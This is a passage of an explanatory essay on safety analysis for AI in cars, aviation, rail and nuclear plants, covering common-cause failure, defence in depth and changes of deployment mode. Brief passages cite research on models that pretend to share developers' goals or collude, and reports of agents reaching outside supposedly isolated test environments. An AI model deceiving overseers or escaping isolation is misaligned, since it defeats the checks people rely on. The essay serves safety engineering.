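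Suppose a lane-keeping system steers towards oncoming traffic on a country road. The severity is S3 and the exposure E4. If tests show that nearly all drivers hold the wheel and correct the error, the controllability is C1 and the total is 8, so the system needs ASIL B. Without a driver, only people in the oncoming cars could avoid the crash, so the analyst would normally choose C3, which raises the requirement to ASIL D.

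The Boeing 737 MAX involved no AI, but it shows the risk of counting on a quick human response in a hazard analysis. Its flight control software could automatically push the nose down based on a single sensor that measured the angle of the airflow. Boeing rated an unintended activation in normal flight as "major", assuming that pilots would recognise it and respond within seconds. US guidance allows a major failure about once in 100,000 flight hours, but a catastrophic one only about once in a billion. Assuming a quick pilot response could therefore lower the reliability required of the system by a factor of up to 10,000.

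In 2018 and 2019, two aircraft crashed after faulty sensor readings repeatedly activated the software, and 346 people died. The US National Transportation Safety Board reported in 2019 that Boeing had tested pilots' responses in a simulator without the other alarms that a failed sensor sets off. In the accidents, the crews faced a shaking control column and conflicting speed and altitude readings at the same time. A US House of Representatives committee found in 2020 that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator, rather than the four seconds the guidance assumed, and had called the result catastrophic.

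The pilots could switch off the motor that moved the tail, so in theory they could intervene. An analyst who is told that people can intervene when an AI fails should ask for response times measured with all the alarms that the failure would cause. If no such measurements exist, it is safer to analyse the system as autonomous operation.

### Hazards without a fault

ISO 26262 covers malfunctions, but a driverless car can cause an accident even when every part works as designed. For example, low sun may hide a white lorry from a camera. ISO 21448 covers such cases and calls the low sun a triggering condition. It divides driving scenarios into four groups by whether they are hazardous and whether the developer knows about them. The developer reduces the known hazardous scenarios by improving the design or restricting where the car may drive, and searches for unknown ones through analysis, simulation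 and road tests. Nobody can list the scenarios that remain unknown, so the developer can only show that they rarely cause harm, which again relies on the 3/n formula and its conditions.

Neither standard was written for systems whose behaviour comes from data. Ullrich and colleagues found that car-industry standards lagged behind general AI standards in addressing such systems and in covering a system's whole life. ISO/PAS 8800, a specification on AI in road vehicles, appeared in December 2024, a month after their survey. It builds on both earlier standards and requires engineers to specify, analyse and check the training data. Developers also have to argue that the remaining risk is acceptable and keep monitoring the AI after release. The specification gives the safety case a structure, but the developer still has to supply the failure rate.

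### When the fallback is the hazard

A relief valve has one safe action, which is to open, but a driverless car that can't continue must choose the right fallback for the situation, such as stopping in its lane or pulling over.

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi braked hard, but hit her and stopped with her trapped underneath. According to an investigation that Cruise commissioned from the law firm Quinn Emanuel and the engineering consultancy Exponent, the software then mistook the collision for a side impact, after which it was programmed to pull over out of traffic. The taxi moved off and dragged the woman about 20 feet, at up to 7.7 miles per hour.

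Pulling over makes sense after most minor collisions, and the car carried out the manoeuvre as programmed. The command to pull over was unsafe only because of the context, and STPA is designed to find this kind of hazard. The fallback also depended on the same perception system that had just made an error. Cruise had remote staff, but at that speed the car covered 20 feet in a few seconds, too little time for someone to understand the camera images and intervene.

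Cruise recalled 950 cars and changed their software so that they would stay in place after a similar collision. It estimated that, without the change, a crash with such a risk of serious injury could recur once every 10 million to 100 million miles. If, for illustration, its cars pulled over automatically once every 10,000 miles, between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000 of those pullovers would be dangerous. A fallback such as pulling over therefore needs its own failure target, like any other safety function.

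Road experience was unlikely to reveal the problem in advance. The fleet had driven about 5 million miles without drivers by then. At Cruise's estimated rates, the chance of at least one such event in that distance is between 5 and 39 per cent. An analyst could have found the problem earlier by asking when each fallback would make things worse.

Staying still isn't always safe, for example on a railway crossing or in front of a fire engine. In December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco darkened many traffic lights, and a number of Waymo's driverless taxis held up traffic while they waited for remote staff to confirm what to do. Waymo said that the cars could normally handle dark lights, but that so many requests at once had caused a backlog. Remote operators who can help a single car may not be available when many cars need help at the same time.

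### What the crash data support

Waymo's fleet provides the best statistical evidence for any AI in these two modes. Kusano and colleagues (*Traffic Injury Prevention*, 2025) compared its crash rates over 56.7 million driverless miles with estimated rates for human drivers in the same cities. Waymo's cars had 92 per cent fewer crashes that injured a pedestrian and 96 per cent fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at junctions. They had 85 per cent fewer crashes that caused a suspected serious injury or worse (95 per cent confidence interval 39 to 99 per cent).

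The researchers work for Waymo, but others can check the company's crash counts because it has to report them to the US government. The crash figures for human drivers are less certain because people don't report every crash to the police, and the researchers had to adjust for this. Even so, these problems can't easily explain such large differences.

The study provides much less evidence about deaths. Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation calculated in 2016 that a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a fatal crash to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that it is no more deadly than human drivers. That figure follows from the same 3/n formula, with a human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. The study covers 56.7 million miles, about a fifth of the required distance.

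The miles also come from many software versions, so they are evidence about the fleet and how the company develops it, and only indirectly about the version now on the road. A regulator can accept such indirect evidence if each new version passes extensive tests and the company would quickly notice a rise in minor crashes. The evidence doesn't transfer to another company's cars, or to a city with heavy snow.

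International rules are moving in the same direction. UN Regulation No. 157, in force since 2021, covers cars that drive themselves on motorways but can ask the driver to take over. If the driver doesn't respond, the car must stop by itself, normally no sooner than ten seconds after the request. It must drive safely until then, so its safety doesn't depend on the driver responding immediately.

In January 2026, a UN working party approved a draft global regulation on driverless cars and sent it to the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, which scheduled a vote for June. The draft requires the manufacturer to present a safety case, operate a safety management system and report on its cars in service. It therefore relies partly on evidence that is available only after deployment. This is tolerable for cars because a single failure harms few people and a regulator can then stop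 the fleet.

### What rail, aviation and nuclear power accept

Railways accepted autonomous operation long before machine learning. The metro in Lille has run without drivers since 1983. On such lines, tunnels, fences and often platform doors keep people and cars off the track, and conventional signalling keeps the trains apart. The trains therefore don't need AI to recognise their surroundings.

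A driverless train on an open line with level crossings would have to detect obstacles, and a learned model is the obvious candidate for this task. The railway software standard EN 50128, which EN 50716 replaced in 2023, advised against using AI for fault correction at SIL 1 and above, and IEC 61508 advises against it at SIL 2 and above. This guidance concerns an older and narrower use of AI, so it doesn't forbid a learned obstacle detector, but it gives the developer no way to justify one.

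Aviation also has autonomous systems that don't use machine learning, such as Garmin's Autoland, which can land a light aircraft if the pilot collapses and which the US Federal Aviation Administration first certified in 2020. The 2024 guidance on learned models from EASA, the European regulator, covers only its levels 1 and 2, which leaves out advanced automation. Joint industry committees are writing a standard for machine learning in aircraft, but had not published it when Pai wrote in 2025. Pai expects future rules to require numerical targets for learned components, which aviation has never set for conventional software. Judging by the No Entry sign detector, such components will probably come first in functions whose failure has minor consequences and where pilots remain the main safeguard.

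Nuclear regulators are the most cautious. They expect a safety system to act the same way every time and within tight time limits, as *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) notes, citing the nuclear standard IEEE 603. CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC haven't banned AI from safety functions, but they say the consequences of failure may be so high in some applications that its use would be very challenging to justify. Where no conventional technology could prevent those consequences, they say AI would first need verification methods that may not exist yet. In their view, current standards for nuclear AI don't give enough assurance for high-consequence uses, and new ones are unlikely to arrive soon. IEC's 2023 technical report, *Nuclear facilities instrumentation and control and electrical power systems*, outlines possible uses of AI and proposes a structure for future standards.

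Adelard warns that AI may not be feasible in some safety-critical applications. It recommends that the UK regulator develop and try out its methods on AI that has only limited control before turning to full autonomy. It considers the industry to be early in the first phase.

The regulators' practical trials have been similarly cautious. ONR (2026) describes a project with the Environment Agency, the Health and Safety Executive and several nuclear companies that examined two uses of AI to analyse images or video for purposes such as inspection and monitoring. The resulting report, ONR's *Regulatory sandboxing*, is explicitly not a formal regulatory position. An earlier UK pilot recommended introducing AI in phases and providing a separate hazard analysis for each potential deployment mode, according to World Nuclear News' *UK regulators consider application of AI in nuclear sector*.

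Nuclear News' *OECD NEA project gets ahead of AI use in nuclear industry* (2026) reports that the first exercise of an international project at the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency (NEA) covered AI for real-time plant monitoring. Regulators from Canada, France, Japan, Spain, the UK and the US support the project, according to NEA's *International RegLab Project reports on AI use in nuclear power plant operations*. Monitoring can inform an operator without giving the AI authority to act.

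China's plans are more ambitious. On 17 July 2026, the Institute of Modern Physics of the Chinese Academy of Sciences presented a road map for using AI throughout the life of a new type of reactor, from design and commissioning to operation and maintenance. Shanghai Municipal Government's *AI road map unveiled to advance intelligent nuclear energy systems* (2026) describes nuclear energy as a field with zero tolerance for safety failures. One of the plan's five layers is control of the physical system. According to the Institute of Modern Physics' *AI Road Map Unveiled to Advance Intelligent Nuclear Energy Systems* (2026), the plan combines data with physical models and expert knowledge, which the institute's deputy director, He Yuan, says is meant to reconcile unpredictable AI with strict safety requirements.

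The road map is a research institute's proposal, not a licence or a rule, and the facility that will test the reactor design is still under construction. The design also makes AI control easier to justify than it would be in an ordinary reactor. The reactor is subcritical, which means it needs a particle accelerator to sustain a chain reaction. If a conventional circuit switches off the accelerator's beam, the chain reaction dies away whatever the AI does, although the fuel still needs cooling. With such a circuit and independent cooling, the AI would be a controller with independent protection. Deciding when to switch off the beam would be a safety function, and it is unclear from the institute's announcement whether an AI would ever do that.

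## Does defence in depth still work when one of the layers is an AI?

It takes about 30,000 test demands to show that an AI fails less than once in 10,000 demands, but only about 30 to show that it fails less than once in ten. Four independent safeguards that each fail one time in ten would all fail together once in 10,000 demands. An AI that could never be the only safeguard might therefore be good enough as one layer of several. *Defence in Depth in Nuclear Safety* (1996), a report by an advisory group to the International Atomic Energy Agency, makes the same point about nuclear plants. With several independent levels of defence, each component needs only moderate reliability, and engineers can observe a moderate failure rate in practice. With fewer levels, or levels that depend on one another, the required failure rates become too low to observe.

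The case for an AI layer thus depends on the layers being independent. An AI can undermine that independence by linking layers that used to be separate or by failing on the same demands as the layer behind it.

### The five levels

Several physical barriers contain a reactor's radioactive material: usually the fuel itself, the metal tubes around it, the cooling system boundary and the containment building. The levels of defence protect these barriers. Early reactors generally had three levels, and engineers added accident management and off-site emergency response as they learned more about severe accidents, especially after Three Mile Island in 1979.

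A pump supplies water to a reactor's steam generators, and good maintenance should keep it running (Level 1). If it stops, the control system cuts the reactor's power to match the remaining flow (Level 2). If that isn't enough, the reactor shuts down and emergency pumps cool it (Level 3). If those fail too, the crew feeds in fresh water from any available source, or vents the containment through filters (Level 4). If a large amount of radioactive material still escapes, the authorities tell residents to shelter or leave (Level 5).

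The objectives in the table follow IAEA's *Assessment of Defence in Depth for Nuclear Power Plants* (2024), but the uses of AI are illustrations.

| Level and objective | What an AI could do there | What its failure would remove |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Prevent abnormal operation and failures | Plan maintenance, or hold flows and temperatures steady | The margin that keeps disturbances rare |
| 2. Control abnormal operation and detect failures | Recognise a failing pump early and reduce power | The early correction, so a minor fault reaches the safety systems |
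| 3. Control the accidents the plant was designed for | Start emergency cooling, or diagnose the accident for the crew | The main protection against core damage |
| 4. Control severe accidents and limit their effects | Estimate the state of a damaged core and advise when to vent | A usable picture of the plant when many instruments have failed |
| 5. Limit the harm from a large release | Forecast the plume and advise whom to evacuate | Time, and possibly the right direction to leave in |

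An AI at Level 1 has four levels behind it and plenty of records of normal operation to learn from. An AI at Level 4 has only the Level 5 emergency plan behind it, and severe accidents are so rare that developers would have to train it almost entirely on simulations. At Level 5, a wrong plume forecast could send people into the plume, with no further level to correct it.

The IAEA wants the levels of defence to be as independent as reasonably practicable, particularly Levels 3 and 4. Some countries count the extra equipment that prevents core melting after multiple failures as part of Level 3, and others count it as part of Level 4. An analyst checking whether an AI makes these two levels less independent should therefore look at the equipment the AI affects, not at the level numbers in the safety case.

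### One AI on several levels

The 1996 report gives special attention to fires, floods and earthquakes because each can cause an accident and also disable the means of coping with it. An AI that serves several levels needs the same attention, because a wrong output can reach every level it serves at once. Concrete walls and distance, the usual protection against fire, don't stop a wrong output from spreading.

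One way an AI error can defeat several levels of defence at once is through the sensor data they share. Suppose a model fills in readings for failed sensors and calculates a normal water flow although the pump has stopped. The controller makes no adjustment, and the early-warning system finds no fault. If the safety system uses the same value, it doesn't start the emergency pumps, so the first three levels all fail because of one wrong value.

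An AI can also weaken several levels more slowly, through maintenance. Say the supply pump causes a disturbance once in ten years, Level 2 fails to contain one disturbance in ten, Level 3 fails once in 1,000 demands and Level 4 once in ten. If the levels are independent, this pump leads to a large release about once in a million years. If one AI plans the maintenance for all four levels and overestimates the condition of the equipment, so that all four failure rates double, the release frequency rises sixteenfold, to about once in 62,500 years. Each maintenance team would see at most that its own equipment fails twice as often, and might take years to notice this in equipment that rarely runs.

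The later levels of defence all depend on accurate information about the plant's condition. The crew needs it to choose an emergency procedure, the technical support centre needs it to manage a severe accident, and IAEA requirements also oblige the plant to supply key readings to emergency response facilities. If one AI summarises the readings for all of them, an error in the summary can mislead them all. The 1996 report warns that wrong actions by operators, sometimes prompted by misleading instruments, have considerable potential to trigger common-cause failures, and cites Three Mile Island and Chernobyl. Some countries have a safety engineer work in parallel with the crew during abnormal events, but the engineer adds little if both read the same AI summary.

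New links can also appear after the safety case is finished. CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC describe a vision model that detects fires in an auxiliary building and is later reused in a room with safety equipment. The regulators are concerned that the model may perform differently in the new room. Reusing it also means that two previously independent fire detection systems now share a model, so if the model misses a type of smoke in one place, it will probably miss it in the other.

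Valiaveedu (2026), in *Operability and Functionality within Advanced Cyber Systems*, proposes that analysts treat AI as a dependent failure mode instead of assuming independence. He distinguishes faults in a single function, such as detection or monitoring, from cross-cutting faults in the data or the model. Training data without rare events is a cross-cutting fault because it weakens every function built on that data, so engineers can't remove it by repairing one function. The distinction helps analysts decide how widely to investigate after an error, but the paper offers no dependence model or numbers, so they can't put it into a fault tree as it stands.

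### The arithmetic of independence

The chance that two safeguards both fail on the same demand is

P(both fail) = P(first fails) × P(second fails, given that the first has failed)

If the safeguards are independent, the failure of the first does not change the probability that the second fails, so the last term is the second safeguard's own PFD. Two safeguards, each with a PFD of 0.01, then fail together with a probability of 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001, or once in 10,000 demands.

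The beta-factor model is the simplest way to allow for common causes. It assumes that a share β of each safeguard's failures comes from causes that disable both. With p for the PFD of each safeguard, the common part is βp and the independent part is (1 − β)p. Both safeguards fail if the common cause occurs, or if each fails separately:

P(both fail) ≈ βp + [(1 − β)p]²

With p = 0.01 and β = 10 per cent, this gives 0.001 + 0.009² = 0.001081, or about one failure in 925 demands. The pair fails almost eleven times as often as it would if all failures were independent. The common cause accounts for more than 90 per cent of the remaining risk, so reducing independent failures hardly helps.

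A third safeguard hardly helps either if it shares the cause:

| Share of failures from a common cause | Two safeguards fail together once in | Three safeguards fail together once in |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10,000 demands | 1,000,000 demands |
| 1% | 5,050 | 9,900 |
| 10% | 925 | 999 |
| 50% | 199 | 200 |
| 100% | 100 | 100 |

For pumps and valves, engineers can base β on maintenance records. Most AI layers have no such records. Two copies of one model given the same input are a trivial exception, because β for the model's own errors is then 100 per cent. Touzet and colleagues add that published attempts to quantify AI risk tend to overlook dependencies between events.

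Safeguards can also fail together without sharing a part, a supplier or a line of code, if both are more likely to fail on the same demands. For example, two separately trained models might detect every pipe leak except the 2 per cent that happen behind a cloud of steam, where each model misses half, independently of the other. Each model's PFD is 0.02 × 0.5, or 0.01. The probability that both miss a leak is 0.02 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.005. That is 50 times the 0.0001 given by multiplying the two PFDs, and about as bad as a β of 50 per cent.

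Let q be the chance that a safeguard fails on a particular demand, and assume it is the same for both safeguards. The probability that both fail is then the average of q² over all demands, which equals the square of the average of q plus the variance of q. Multiplying the PFDs is therefore right only if the variance is zero, meaning that every demand is equally hard, which is never true for an AI.

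### Do separately written programs fail separately?

Software engineers faced this problem long before machine learning. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, in the hope that they will make different mistakes, and a voter takes the majority answer. The blog post *Reliability via N-version programming* (Shape of Code, 2026) dates the proposal to 1978.

In the classic test, published in 1986 as *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson had students at two US universities write 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. The students all worked from one carefully corrected specification and were told not to discuss the project. Each version had to pass its own set of 200 random tests, so that the testing wouldn't remove the same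 faults from every version. The researchers then ran all 27 on a million random cases and compared the results with those of a 28th, heavily tested program.

Of the 27 programs, six never failed and 23 were right on more than 99.9 per cent of the million cases. Yet on some cases as many as eight programs failed together. If failures were independent, the probability of eight programs failing together on any of the million cases would be less than one in ten billion, even if every program were as unreliable as those figures allow. The researchers reject the assumption that failures were independent at the 99 per cent confidence level, in a passage quoted by Ganssle, editor of The Embedded Muse, on his blog.

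Knight and Leveson had suspected this because people tend to make the same mistakes on a hard problem, for example at boundary conditions, even when they work alone. Their students also named surprisingly similar parts of the task as the most difficult. As with the steam cloud, some inputs are harder for everybody.

Supporters of N-version programming attacked the study. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused some of them of misstating what the experiment had done. The experiment is limited, because it covered only one problem and most of the programmers had only a few months' work experience. It also doesn't prove that diversity is useless, since 19 correct versions would outvote eight wrong ones. But a real system has two or three versions, not 27, and the experiment does rule out multiplying their failure probabilities without further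 evidence.

That evidence is hard to obtain. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, concluded that experiments can't justify the independence assumption at very high reliability, and that the informal arguments for it are too weak to justify treating it as an axiom. Testing is difficult even at lower reliability. Supporting a PFD of 0.01 takes about 300 demands without a failure, so testing two safeguards separately takes about 600. Multiplying their PFDs gives a joint failure probability of 0.0001, but only if they fail independently. Supporting that figure without assuming independence takes about 30,000 demands on the pair without a joint failure.

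### Different models, same mistakes

Language models have revived N-version programming by making extra versions of a program cheap to produce. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) repeats Knight and Leveson's experiment on the same specification, using programs written by AI agents. It covers 23 models and 69 combinations of agent software, model and programming language, and shows that agents can cheaply produce enough versions for the method. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) tests 12 models on 224 problems in five programming languages with three ways of prompting. Varying these factors separately is useful to a plant that wants diverse AI-written code, because changing the programming language costs much less than finding an unrelated model. Both studies test code, so they are more relevant to AI as a development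 tool than to a model that interprets sensor readings.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest measurement of shared errors, covering more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. If a question has three wrong options, two models choosing among them at random would agree a third of the time. Models with the same architecture or provider shared more errors, but the errors of larger, more accurate models were highly correlated even across providers.

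If a designer compares two models and raises an alarm when they disagree, a 60 per cent agreement rate means there is no alarm in six out of ten cases where both are wrong. The figure comes from test questions and shouldn't go into a plant's fault tree, because the models may be much more or much less alike in the plant. The finding about accurate models is more worrying, because a plant that buys the two best models available, from two companies, may get less diversity than it expects.

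*AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) raises the same issue about techniques meant to stop highly capable, general-purpose AI from causing harm. Ten techniques that each fail one time in ten would all fail together once in ten billion times if their failures were independent. With perfectly correlated failures, they would all fail together one time in ten, no better than a single technique.

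They assessed seven techniques against seven conditions that could defeat them, such as a model that only pretends to share its developers' goals, or several models that collude. Training on human ratings, training on another AI's ratings, and training a strong model on a weaker supervisor's labels all take few resources to apply to current models, but they turned out to share nearly all their weaknesses. In all three, developers first train a model on large amounts of general data and then adjust its behaviour. Two other techniques, debate and representation engineering, looked more complementary. In debate, two AIs argue opposite sides before a human judge. In representation engineering, researchers find and alter the patterns inside a model that correspond to concepts such as honesty.

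These are the researchers' own judgements, which they call exploratory, and they did not measure failure rates. The reasoning still applies to a plant that uses one language model to check another's advice. If developers trained both models in the same way, the checker may be weakest in the same areas as the adviser.

Dung and Mai also argue that a technique with unusual weaknesses can be worth more than a more reliable one that shares its weaknesses with the rest. The beta-factor formula supports this. Suppose an AI layer has a PFD of 0.01 and a designer can add one more safeguard. If the designer adds a second AI that has the same PFD and shares half its failures with the first, both layers fail together about once in 199 demands. If the designer instead adds a crude float switch that fails one time in ten, but independently of the AI, both fail together once in 1,000 demands. Joint failure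 is about five times less likely with the switch, even though the switch alone fails ten times as often as the second AI.

### Do layers hide one another's failures?

An older objection to defence in depth would hold even if the layers were fully independent. When a later layer catches an error, nothing bad happens, so nobody investigates the layer that failed. People who know that other layers exist may also take less care with their own layer.

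An AI controller can make the first problem worse by controlling the process well. For example, if deposits slowly clog a cooler, the AI might keep the temperature on target by opening the cooling valve 2 percentage points further each month. If the valve started half open, it is fully open after 25 months, and the AI cannot add more cooling on the next hot day. A worse controller would have let the temperature drift within the first few months, and someone would have cleaned the cooler.

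Complacency about the existing layers can leave a plant less safe than it was before it added an AI. Suppose a process places one demand a year on a trip with a PFD of 0.01, so the expected frequency is one accident in 100 years. The company adds an AI that prevents nine in ten demands, and the frequency falls to one in 1,000 years. Because the trip is now rarely needed, a manager makes its test interval ten times longer, which raises its PFD to about 0.1 and brings the frequency back to one in 100 years. If the plant then changes and the AI stops preventing demands, the frequency rises to one in ten years, ten times what it was before the company added the AI.

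IAEA's 1996 report addresses both problems. Having several layers doesn't justify running a plant without one of them. It also doesn't replace a thorough search for the root causes of incidents, especially those that reveal a hidden weakness in more than one layer. An incident that would have become an accident under slightly different conditions is a precursor, and the plant should analyse it as one. Safety systems also need to be testable, so that the plant has clear evidence that they are available.

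Testing and alarms work very well for equipment that breaks. A safeguard that breaks once in ten years and is tested yearly has a probability of failure on demand (PFD) of about 0.05. The other layers can mask a breakdown until the next test, but if an alarm reports it immediately and technicians repair it within two days, the PFD falls to about 0.0005.

The reply is less complete for an AI. An alarm can show that the AI's computer has stopped, but not that a plausible output is wrong. CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC suggest that AI systems may need alarms for questionable performance. For the clogged cooler, engineers could set such an alarm to sound when the valve is 20 points further open than it should be for the weather. They could also compare the AI's output with a simple calculation based on a different sensor. Both methods require someone to know what a reasonable value is.

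When an operator rejects an AI's wrong diagnosis or a trip stops a tank from overfilling, the plant should record the AI's failure as well as the next layer's success. Without these records, an AI whose failures other layers have caught ten times looks as reliable as one that has never failed, and nobody can estimate the dependence between the layers.

### How to design around an AI layer

For every accident that could cause serious harm, at least one adequate layer should not depend on AI for anything, including its sensor, logic, valve, set point and test interval. The full independence check is the same as for any AI controller with separate protection, but the analyst has to repeat it for each pair of layers.

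Valiaveedu uses the term "Guardian Angel" for a conventional system that takes over from the AI when the risk rises. If the takeover depends on the AI's estimate of its own certainty, it won't happen when the AI is wrong but its estimated certainty is high.

The AI-free layer should be as simple as the job allows. Conventional limits on the AI's output also help. The three regulators note that if every output within the permitted range is safe, trust can rest on the overall architecture rather than on the AI. This is easiest to ensure for numeric outputs, such as a valve position, and hardest for free text, such as a paragraph of advice.

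Where a plant uses more than one AI, each should have different training data and a different supplier. Products from different brands may still run on the same underlying model, or their developers may have used the same simulator or labelled images, so the buyer has to ask what the products share. Updating the systems on different dates also helps, so that a faulty update doesn't reach two layers in the same week. The regulators recommend dividing AI into small modules so that an error stays in one of them, but this works only if the modules don't share the faulty data.

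If nobody has shown that a layer is independent, the analysis should give it no credit. Two safeguards can't both fail more often than the better one fails alone, so the smaller PFD is a safe claim for the pair, however strongly they depend on each other. For a trip with a PFD of 0.01 and an AI monitor with a PFD of 0.1, the safe claim is 0.01. The monitor may well make the plant safer, but the safety case doesn't rely on it.

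A company that wants credit for the monitor can test it in a simulator, where engineers disable the trip in the ways it really fails and check whether the AI catches the demand. If it does so in 30 runs out of 30, its probability of failing when the trip has failed is below about one in ten with 95 per cent confidence, and the company can claim 0.001 for the pair. The test needs few runs because it measures the conditional probability in the first formula directly. It is worthless if the runs leave out the frozen level gauge that would mislead both the trip and the AI.

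For some hazards, such as a child stepping out from between parked cars, an AI-free layer isn't possible. The nuclear equivalent is a sudden rupture of the reactor vessel, for which independent levels of defence may not be feasible. For such cases, IAEA's 1996 report recommends precautions including better materials, regular inspection, the choice of site and extra safety margins. The closest equivalent to an extra margin for a driverless car is a lower speed in streets with parked cars. Its braking distance at 20 miles per hour is less than half that at 30, whether or not the AI has recognised anything yet.

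## What happens to the analysis when the mode changes?

Independent layers and conventional limits protect a plant only while the AI does the job that the analysts examined. If the AI takes on a different job, the old analysis can stop describing the plant, even if it was correct for the original job. Companies usually review equipment changes because someone has to order a pump or edit a set point, but a deployment mode can change without either, so the change may not trigger a review.

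### From incident search to live advice

Suppose engineers at a nuclear plant use a language model to search reports of past events. One engineer asks why cooling-water pumps have tripped, and the tool lists twelve events, nine of them caused by clogged strainers. The engineer spends a week reading the reports and then schedules more frequent cleaning.

A year later, the IT department adds the search box to a control room display because operators asked for it. A software update then makes the tool run a search whenever an alarm sounds. One night a pump trips, and the tool lists clogged strainers first because they are the most common cause in the records. The actual cause is a leak, which the operator has ten minutes to find.

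The model and its test results are the same. But the testers asked complete questions about finished events with known causes, while an alarm gives only partial information about an event that nobody understands yet. Even if the tool answered 95 per cent of the test questions correctly, analysts can infer little from that about its error rate during a disturbance. The week of checking, which the analysts counted as the safeguard, is also no longer available.

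Bye asks how a plant can find such hidden links, and doubts that there is a fixed answer. In his diagram of a nuclear plant, one possible weak link runs from the cyber defence centre to the control room, even though administrative systems have no direct link to the plant's online systems.

### From advice to control

An advisory system in effect controls the process once operators accept nearly everything it recommends, whether from automation bias or because the system is usually right. Plant staff can detect this by tracking how much advice the operators reject and how much of the advice was wrong.

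Suppose an AI makes 300 recommendations a month. Engineers who review them afterwards find that 18 were wrong, but the operators rejected only three. Even if all three rejections were justified, the operators accepted 15 of the 18 wrong recommendations. In general:

share of wrong advice caught ≤ share of all advice rejected ÷ share of all advice that is wrong

Here the operators rejected 1 per cent of the advice and 6 per cent was wrong, so they caught at most one error in six. If the analysts assumed that operators would catch nine in ten, their analysis no longer holds. For example, if unchecked wrong advice would cause two dangerous pressure rises a year and the automatic trip has a PFD of 0.01, the analysts would have expected 0.2 demands a year on the trip and one accident in 500 years. At the operators' actual catch rate, there would be at least 1.7 demands a year and, at best, one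 accident in 60 years.

At Yokkaichi, the companies planned the move from AI advice to AI control and kept fixed limits and interlocks in place. A crew that gradually stops questioning the AI's advice has in effect made the same move, but may have no such limits. The company can try to get operators to question the advice more, but it is safer to treat the system as AI control with independent protection and improve the trip accordingly.

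### From one building to another

A model can also change modes when a company reuses it elsewhere. If a company moves a fire-detection model from an auxiliary building to a room with safety equipment, CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC advise checking the new operating conditions and the model's limits if the original developers didn't consider that room. They raise the same concern about using a weld inspection model on a different type of metal.

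Suppose the camera system detected all 300 staged fires in the auxiliary building, which supports a PFD below 0.01. In the equipment room, four in ten fires start inside closed steel cabinets, and the system fails to detect half of those in time. Its PFD there is at least 0.4 × 0.5, or 0.2. Another 300 fires in the auxiliary building would not reveal the problem. Nobody would light test fires beside safety equipment, so the engineers need a mock-up of the equipment room with the same cabinets, lighting and ventilation.

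The alarm may also have a different purpose in the new room. In the auxiliary building, it went to a guard, who looked at the picture and called the fire brigade. In the equipment room, designers might let it release extinguishing gas directly, which would make it an AI safety function. A false alarm could then endanger anyone in the room, whereas before it only sent the guard on a short walk.

A purchasing department may see a change of deployment mode as a repeat order for a proven product. The order form should therefore require the buyer to state where the system will be used, what it will trigger and what backs it up.

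### An agent with more access than planned

One new permission can change a tool-using agent's mode. Suppose an agent reads equipment records and drafts maintenance work orders, which a planner approves. The analysts class it as offline support because it can't write to any plant system. Six months later, the planner gives it a password so it can close routine orders overnight. If the agent wrongly closes an order to test a trip, the maintenance system records the test as done, and no technician does it.

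Carlucci and colleagues identified a mismatch between the safeguards and the model's actual capabilities or autonomy as one hazard for coding agents. The public documents they studied describe controls on what an agent may do, but don't identify who writes the rules for those controls. Reviewers check changes one at a time, so they can miss the combined effect of a series of small permissions. The documents also name someone who can widen an agent's deployment, but nobody who can narrow it. A plant should give one person the authority to do both.

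In 2026, several AI developers reported that agents had reached outside systems from test environments that the developers had assumed were isolated. Engineers must therefore verify isolation before a hazard analysis relies on it. At a plant, they can log in to the agent's computer with the agent's account and try every connection that the analysts ruled out, including the internet, the control network and write access to records. A failed attempt shows only that one route is blocked, so a hardware link that carries data in one direction is better evidence of isolation than a firewall rule.

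### Retraining and supplier updates

Planned changes are easier to manage because they are known in advance. Retraining can correct for drift in the data, but CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC warn that it can introduce new biases or fit the model too closely to its new examples. IET recommends automated tests that check each changed model against the original pass criteria. IET also suggests that if a person would need a competency test to do the AI's work, the AI should be tested regularly against similar criteria.

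A retrained model can score better than the old one and still make new errors. Suppose the old model failed 20 of 1,000 test cases and the retrained one fails 15, but 10 of those 15 are cases the old model handled correctly. Operators who have learned to distrust the AI in the original 20 cases have no reason to distrust it in the 10 it now gets wrong.

*Update Opacity* (Ferrario and Hatherley, 2026) analyses cases where users can't tell why the same input gives a different output after an update. Telling users about every change would overload them, so the paper proposes thresholds for which changes to disclose and to whom. For a control room, a list of newly failing cases is probably more useful than the overall score.

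A supplier may replace the underlying model without telling the plant, so the purchase contract should lock the model version, require notice of any change and let the plant return to the old version.

*One Checkpoint, Many Runs* (2026) explains that, under the EU's AI Act, a third party that substantially modifies a high-risk system becomes its provider, with a provider's duties. It adds that retraining counts as a substantial modification only if the initial conformity assessment did not foresee it. A power station that retrains a supplier's alarm filter in a way the assessment did not foresee could therefore become its provider. But Ferrario and Hatherley point out that changes too small to require a new assessment can still affect how far users should rely on the system.

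### Handover and degraded operation

The analysis also has to cover mode changes that last only a few minutes or days. Suppose the AI on the solvent tank asks the operator to take over when the tank is 70 per cent full. At the worst rate of 4 percentage points a minute, the level reaches the trip point of 88 per cent after four and a half minutes. An operator who needs five minutes to notice the request, understand the situation and close the inlet will be too late, so the analyst should count the handover as a demand on the trip.

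CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC also ask when and how control can return to the AI. If the AI resumes while the level is still falling after the operator's correction, it may open the inlet too far. The plant could require the level to stay steady for ten minutes before the AI resumes control.

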